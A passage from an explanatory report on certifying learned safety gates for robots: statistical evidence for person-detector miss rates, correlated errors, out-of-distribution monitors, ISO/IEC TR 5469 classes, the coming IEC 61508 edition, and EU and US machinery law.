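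Kurzidem and colleagues combine the two questions, and their calculation shows how easily this goes wrong. They want to meet the PL b limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour with a detector that misses a person in 25.18% of difficult images. If the arm stops whenever any of nine consecutive images shows a person, the chance of missing the person in all nine is

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

which is below 10⁻⁵. But this is a chance per approach, not per hour. If workers approach the arm 30 times an hour, the detector would miss about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ of them per hour, twelve times the limit.

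A larger problem, which the researchers point out, is that the calculation works only if the nine images are statistically independent. At 30 images a second, all nine are taken within a third of a second and show the same person crouching over the same shoe. A detector that misses the person in the first image will probably miss them in the other eight. Waiting for the ninth image also takes time, so the arm needs a larger zone.

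### Two detectors that miss the same person

Using two detectors raises the same difficulty. If each misses one approach in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person in one approach out of 10,000. But suppose 2% of approaches are hard, because the person is crouching or partly hidden, and all the misses occur there. Each detector then misses half of the hard cases, and both miss the same person in a quarter of them. That is one in 200 of all approaches, 50 times the rate for unrelated misses. This can happen even if the detectors share no code, as long as the same people are hard for both to detect.

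The classic evidence comes from ordinary software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification without working together. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases.

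Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later found that some programmers had made quite different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

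The experiment covered one problem and one group of programmers, so the factor of ten does not carry over to other systems. It does show that developing programs separately does not guarantee that they are independent. Neural networks have even more in common than those students' programs, because their developers often use the same public data and similar designs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Networks that detect people are different from language models, but two of them trained mostly on upright pedestrians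 could both miss the same crouching worker because of that training.

It is better to pair a camera with a sensor that works differently. Klüver and colleagues describe such diversity as the standard remedy for systematic faults, and note that a learned component could add diversity to a conventional system. Kurzidem and colleagues added an ordinary program that detects motion, which should detect someone who walks past in an unusual suit. But it may miss a person who has collapsed and is lying still, and the pose may cause the network to miss that person too.

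Engineers can measure how much a second sensor helps by testing it on the first one's misses. The 1,897 cases in which the Fraunhofer detector missed a person would make a good test. If a second sensor had caught them all, the rule of three would put its miss rate in such cases below about 0.16%, provided the images were independent. The real bound would be weaker because many images from one laboratory show the same few people.

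### Making the target smaller

Developers can limit the conditions the detector has to handle. Kurzidem and colleagues specify an indoor hall, trained workers and a walking speed of up to 1.6 m/s. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Enhances cleanroom automation safety* (2026) describes an Omron camera module trained on people in cleanroom suits, which distort the shape of the body. Everybody in a cleanroom wears much the same clothing, so a test there comes much closer to covering what the detector will encounter.

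Limits like these don't shorten the test, since the required length, 3/r, is the same in a cleanroom as in a shopping centre. They do make it more believable that conditions stay constant, and they probably improve the detector. However, the site then has to enforce the limits, which even a visitor wearing a winter coat would break.

Giving the detector a smaller job can cut the test on one rig from years to days. Suppose a certified laser scanner handles ordinary approaches, and the learned detector only has to find people who reach over the scanner's plane, which happens in one approach out of 1,000. To keep the total to one miss in 10 million approaches, the detector can miss at most one in 10,000 of these people. Ruling out a higher rate takes 30,000 staged reaches without a miss. At one every ten seconds, one rig could finish them in three and a half days. These numbers are invented,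 and the result depends on the scanner catching nearly everyone else and on the estimate of one in 1,000. Even so, a smaller job is the most promising way to use a learned detector for safety soon.

Simulation can produce millions of approaches cheaply and is excellent for finding failures, but it is much weaker evidence that failures are rare. If one real approach in 10,000 involves something missing from the simulator, such as a worker carrying a mirror, the detector could pass 30 million simulated approaches and still fail in one of every 10,000 real ones. Developers can check for such gaps by comparing simulated and real miss rates in the same situations, but only for situations they already know about.

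A statistical analysis can also use what engineers knew before the test. Suppose an assessor is sure that a detector's failure rate is either 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵ per hour and considers both equally likely. A detector with the lower rate has a 97% chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure, and one with the higher rate has a 5% chance. If the detector passes a test of that length, which is a hundredth of the 30 million hours, the assessor can be 95% confident that it has the lower rate. The test can be this short only because the assessor assumed that no rate in between is possible. A detector with a rate of 10⁻⁶ would pass the same test 74% of the time, so passing does little to distinguish it from one with a rate of 10⁻⁷.

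### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for out-of-distribution inputs could stop the robot when a scene is unlike the training data. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* includes one in a design that also uses body-part detection, depth and motion. NVIDIA's input monitor checks image quality, which is a different test because a sharp, well-lit picture can still show something unfamiliar.

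Measured performance is poor so far. Huang and colleagues reported a score of 0.68 for unfamiliar objects. This means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar object, the monitor rates the unfamiliar one as stranger 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a much better monitor would fall far short of the goal. If a detector misses one approach in 1,000 and the goal is one in 10 million, the monitor has to catch 99.99% of the misses. It must also rarely flag ordinary images. At 30 images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 would stop the robot about every 33 seconds. Designers can have the monitor wait for several strange images in a row before stopping the robot, but then the robot needs a larger zone, just as it did with the nine images.

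A monitor can also miss what the detector misses. It may not flag a worker bending down behind a pallet, because the pallet, the floor and the visible part of the worker's back all appear in the training data. Monitors are useful for detecting changes at a site, such as a new uniform, but no published result yet justifies multiplying a detector's miss rate by a monitor's.

### A trial that could change minds

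A single trial could test both positions. Robots at 20 sites would each carry a certified laser scanner and a learned detector with frozen software. At first, only the scanner could stop the robot. A third recording, such as video from several angles, would capture every approach to the robot, and people who had built neither sensor would use it to count how many each one missed.

Supporters of fixed gates should become more willing to rely on the detector if its miss rate at the first ten sites predicted the rate at the other ten, and if there were enough approaches to support the claim. The miss rate would then hold when a customer installed the detector somewhere new, as a hardware failure rate does. New kinds of miss would also have to become rare as the trial went on.

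Supporters of learned gates should accept that more hours at the old sites won't help if each new site reveals another group of people the detector misses, or if its miss rate varies tenfold between sites that all meet the stated conditions. They should also reconsider replacing the scanner if it causes few false stops, because there would be little to gain.

The scanner could also miss more people who lean over its plane than the detector misses in total. Its PL d certificate would still be correct, because its hardware would not have failed, but a factory that chose the scanner alone because of that certificate would leave more people unprotected than if it had chosen the detector.

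## What standards and law allow

Invanta's learned camera has a certificate for SIL 1, the lowest of the four levels. Under the current 2010 edition of IEC 61508, designers can use artificial intelligence without special justification only at that level.

The software part of that edition grades techniques at each SIL, from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the edition is neutral about AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level, mainly because of complexity.

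A designer may still use a technique rated "not recommended", but must write down the reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree to them. Most robot gates need SIL 2 or PL d, so a company that wants a learned gate first has to persuade its assessor.

The entry in the 2010 table is narrower than people often assume. Its heading, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", refers to using AI to work out how a system should recover from a fault. Engineers who apply it to a network that finds people in camera images are extending it beyond what the table describes. Analog Devices also cites a more favourable passage in the same edition, according to which AI can support supervision efficiently in diverse channels.

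### TR 5469: classes and levels of use

ISO and IEC published fuller advice in 2024 in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical Indian edition. TR 5469 offers a scheme with three classes of technology:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review the technology with existing safety standards |
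| II | Existing standards cover part of the work, and known extra methods can cover the rest |
| III | No known set of methods reduces the risk far enough |

The scheme also has four levels of use, two of which have subdivisions:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that decides when to stop an arm |
| A2 | In the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for sensor faults |
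| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A language model that drafts a distance rule |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model that screens plans before they reach a fixed gate |
| D | Outside the safety function, and cannot affect it | A task controller behind a separate fixed gate |

At levels A to C, existing standards are enough for class I, class II needs extra requirements, and class III has no accepted method. All three classes are acceptable at level D, where separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning while the machine runs. A large network can therefore be acceptable as a task controller even if it is unacceptable as a safety gate.

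### Where the gates fit

A fixed-limit gate contains no AI, so it has no class under TR 5469, but it is still within the report's scope, which includes conventional safety functions for machines that AI controls. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three safe designs from a late draft. In the first, a conventional backup, which may simply be a stop, takes over from the learned component. In the second, a supervisor keeps the component's actions within limits, as a fixed-limit gate does. The third combines several learned components that vote, and is used when there is neither a backup nor known limits. This order of preference is close to what supporters of fixed gates recommend.

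A small verified network that decides when to stop the robot is at level A1, but its class is debatable. TR 5469 accepts some learned parameters as class I if engineers have analysed and verified them. A braking coefficient fitted to 500 test stops could qualify, because an engineer can compare it with the physics of the brakes. The 1,900 parameters in FEARL's small network have no individual physical meaning, and its certificate allows for errors on up to 0.5% of the certified inputs. Class II therefore seems a better fit, with the certificate as one of the extra methods.

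A large vision-language model would be class III, at least with today's methods. Used as the gate itself, it would be at level A1. LEASH, which scores a robot's actions from camera images, would be at level C if a complete fixed gate stood behind it. The scheme has no accepted method for class III at either level, so engineers could not count LEASH towards the required protection.

The language model that Huang and colleagues used to draft a distance rule is at level B. Because the model is also class III, engineers have to verify the finished rule as thoroughly as if they knew nothing about where it came from.

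Different parts of one component can belong to different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic may be class I while the trained network is class II or III. A safety certificate for a chip and its libraries therefore doesn't determine the class of the network that runs on them.

### When a task controller affects the gate

The line between levels C and D is less clear than it looks in the table. TR 5469 gives AI that changes how often the safety system has to act as an example of level C, and that description could apply to many task controllers.

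Suppose a gate fails dangerously 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and a daily test finds each failure after 12 hours on average. If the task controller proposes one dangerous motion a year, one gets through about once in 460,000 years. If it proposes one every minute, almost every failure of the same gate lets at least one through, which happens about once in 630 years.

In the risk assessment, engineers can assume that the task controller proposes dangerous motions all the time. If the gate is dependable enough under that assumption, a worse task controller cannot invalidate the assessment, and level D is easy to defend. If they instead assume one dangerous proposal a year, they are relying on the task controller to keep such proposals rare and should place it at level C.

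### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 is wrong about how some AI works. In the text he quotes, an AI system consists of a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm is much like ordinary software, so engineers can often check it with existing methods.

Ladkin's counterexample is a modified F-15 that NASA used to test adaptive control. A neural network helped the pilot keep control even when some of the aircraft's control surfaces no longer worked. Such a controller outputs commands to the actuators, not a prediction. The AI is also part of the controller, and a wrong command from it can cause harm directly. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address adaptive controllers. He also objects that it relies on "model" and "algorithm" without defining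 them.

The published text differs from the one Ladkin quotes. It divides AI into a model and its parameters, which is a reasonably good description of a network that outputs motor commands. This answers part of his criticism, but the published scheme still has no route for a safety function that keeps learning in use, as some adaptive controllers do.

Ladkin's most useful point for robots is that any safety function guarding against a bad adaptive controller has to sit between the controller and the actuators, which is where a safety gate sits.

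Ladkin notes that a technical report contains no binding requirements, but that courts and other organisations may treat it as evidence of good professional practice. A company that used a class III model in its safety gate might have to explain that choice after an accident.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is preparing a third edition that brings these classes into the standard itself. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new technical specification.

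That scope does not include class III software. A note says only that engineers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. A company could therefore sell a SIL 2 computer running a vision-language model, but the SIL would not measure how often the model overlooks a knife. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, which covers software, does mention class III, but it is unclear how the draft treats that class.

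Neither document appears to be in force yet. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the edition is still in development, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Part 3 of TS 22440, which gives examples, was a committee draft in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). Part 1 contains the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists its German version as a project with only a planned document number.

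The new edition of IEC 61508 will probably not settle how much evidence a learned gate needs. In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultant expects it to make some provision for non-deterministic algorithms without going into detail, and does not think the topic is ready yet. How much testing is enough also remains open.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards like IEC 61508 are not laws. The European Union's law on selling robots will change on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006.

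Under the regulation, a safety component can consist entirely of software, provided a company sells it separately and its failure would endanger people. A gate that one company sells to robot makers is therefore a product with its own legal requirements. If a robot maker builds its own gate, the gate is part of the robot. The regulation excludes many household appliances, as well as machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It is unclear whether a humanoid that does housework counts as an appliance.

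Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains the safety requirements for control systems. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

A fixed-limit gate meets this requirement easily. A computed gate can probably meet it too, because the formula and the assumed braking power stay the same even though the speed limit changes from moment to moment. The design in which a vision model varies a robot's clearance between 0.3 and 1.0 metres is acceptable only if 0.3 metres is always enough to prevent a collision.

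Section 1.2.1 has further rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A fixed workspace limit is the most direct way to enforce a movement space. The machine must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for a year.

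Section 1.1.9 of the regulation covers accidental and deliberate corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of changes to that software. Checksums, signed settings and change logs help meet these requirements, but the regulation does not prescribe a technique.

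An owner can also take on the duties of a manufacturer by making a "substantial modification" to a robot. For example, an owner might install a task controller that handles knives, which the manufacturer never planned for. This is a substantial modification if it creates a hazard that requires a new protective device, and adding that device means altering the existing safety controls.

### Who checks the design

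The manufacturer of an ordinary industrial robot can assess its own design. Annex I lists products that face stricter procedures. Part A of the list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. It also includes such systems when a manufacturer builds them into its own machine. In both cases, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a member state, must take part in the assessment.

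Part B includes logic units that ensure safety functions, such as a fixed-limit gate sold separately, and devices that detect people. The manufacturer can assess these products itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has formally recognised as a way to meet the law. If harmonised standards don't cover all the requirements, the manufacturer needs a notified body here too.

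The regulation lets the European Commission move products between the two parts. Possible reasons for putting a risky product in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. Both apply to learned gates today, so better standards could eventually support moving them to Part B.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning after the manufacturer has sold them, or it could also cover networks that learned during development and no longer change.

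Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) favours the broad reading, arguing that the risk comes from behaviour people did not program directly and that freezing the weights does not make this behaviour easier to predict. Intertek sells testing services, so the broad reading would bring it customers, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

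Intertek's argument is good as a point about risk but weaker as an interpretation of "self-evolving". Tests of person detectors showed that a frozen network can miss a worker in an unfamiliar suit, and nobody may know until it happens. But a frozen network does not evolve in any ordinary sense. Intertek also notes that a network can respond to patterns it has never encountered, but a laser scanner stops a robot for objects it has never encountered, and nobody calls it self-evolving. Taken literally, the broad reading might even cover a braking coefficient that engineers fitted to test data.

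The dispute probably makes little difference to whether a separately sold person detector needs a notified body. Under the broad reading, a frozen detector falls in Part A and needs one. Under the narrow reading, it falls in Part B as a device that detects people, and it would probably still need one because no harmonised standard under the regulation yet covers its AI.

Which reading applies matters more when a robot maker builds a frozen network into its own gate. Under the narrow reading, the maker could assess the robot without outside help, whereas the broad reading requires a notified body to examine the learned system. A cautious maker will plan for the broad reading until the Commission or a court settles the question, because an unnecessary assessment costs money, but skipping a required one could get the robot pulled from the market.

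### AI rules move into machinery law

The technical requirements of the EU's AI Act could also have applied to a robot with a learned gate, so its maker would have had to follow two overlapping sets of rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, is meant to prevent this. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the new regulation moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI will then apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation.

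The Commission must write those requirements into Annex III through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under an existing law. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* quotes the new text, which requires these acts to apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act by objecting.

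The Machinery Regulation's detailed AI requirements may therefore start up to 18 months after the Regulation itself. The general requirements, including those on limits and corruption, apply throughout. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers may use those the EU has recognised under the AI Act. EUROGIP stresses that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

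The dispute over frozen networks could also affect these duties. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act generally treats an AI safety component as high-risk only if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. If a frozen network in a robot maker's own gate does not trigger such an assessment, the new AI requirements may not apply to it.

### The United States

The United States does not require comparable approval before industrial robots are sold. The main legal duty falls on employers, who have to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has general rules on guarding machines but no specific standard for robots.

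Voluntary industry standards supply most of the detail. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American version of ISO 10218. According to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), another new standard covers what users of mobile robots have to do in daily operation. Because these standards are voluntary, an American factory could install a robot with a learned gate without asking a notified body. If the robot injured someone, the employer might have to justify relying on that gate, and the standards could serve as evidence of what the industry already knew about the hazard.

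### Routes open in December 2026

"Certified" can mean that a testing company such as TÜV has issued a voluntary certificate that a component meets a standard, or that a notified body has carried out an assessment that the law requires. A voluntary IEC 61508 certificate doesn't replace the legal assessment. Gofore notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so a maker who follows it still has to show how the gate meets the legal requirements.

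| Design | Route |
|---|---|
| Fixed-limit gate | Existing standards; the maker can usually assess its own robot |
| Computed gate with no learned parts | Existing standards, with evidence for its timing, its model and its sensors |
| Small frozen network in the gate | Neutral advice at SIL 1; above that, written reasons and the assessor's agreement; in the EU, probably a notified body |
| Large model as the gate | No accepted method |
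| Large model that proposes or screens motions, with a complete fixed gate behind it | Certification of the fixed gate alone |
| Gate that keeps learning in use | A notified body in the EU, but no accepted method for the evidence |

From 20 January 2027, every robot newly sold in the EU must meet the new regulation, even if identical robots were sold earlier under the old directive. A gate under development now should therefore already meet the new rules on fixed limits and corruption.

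A SIL 1 certificate like Invanta's could be enough for the light, slow robots in Class I of ISO 10218. A learned safety function is therefore easiest to certify on robots that can do relatively little harm if it fails.
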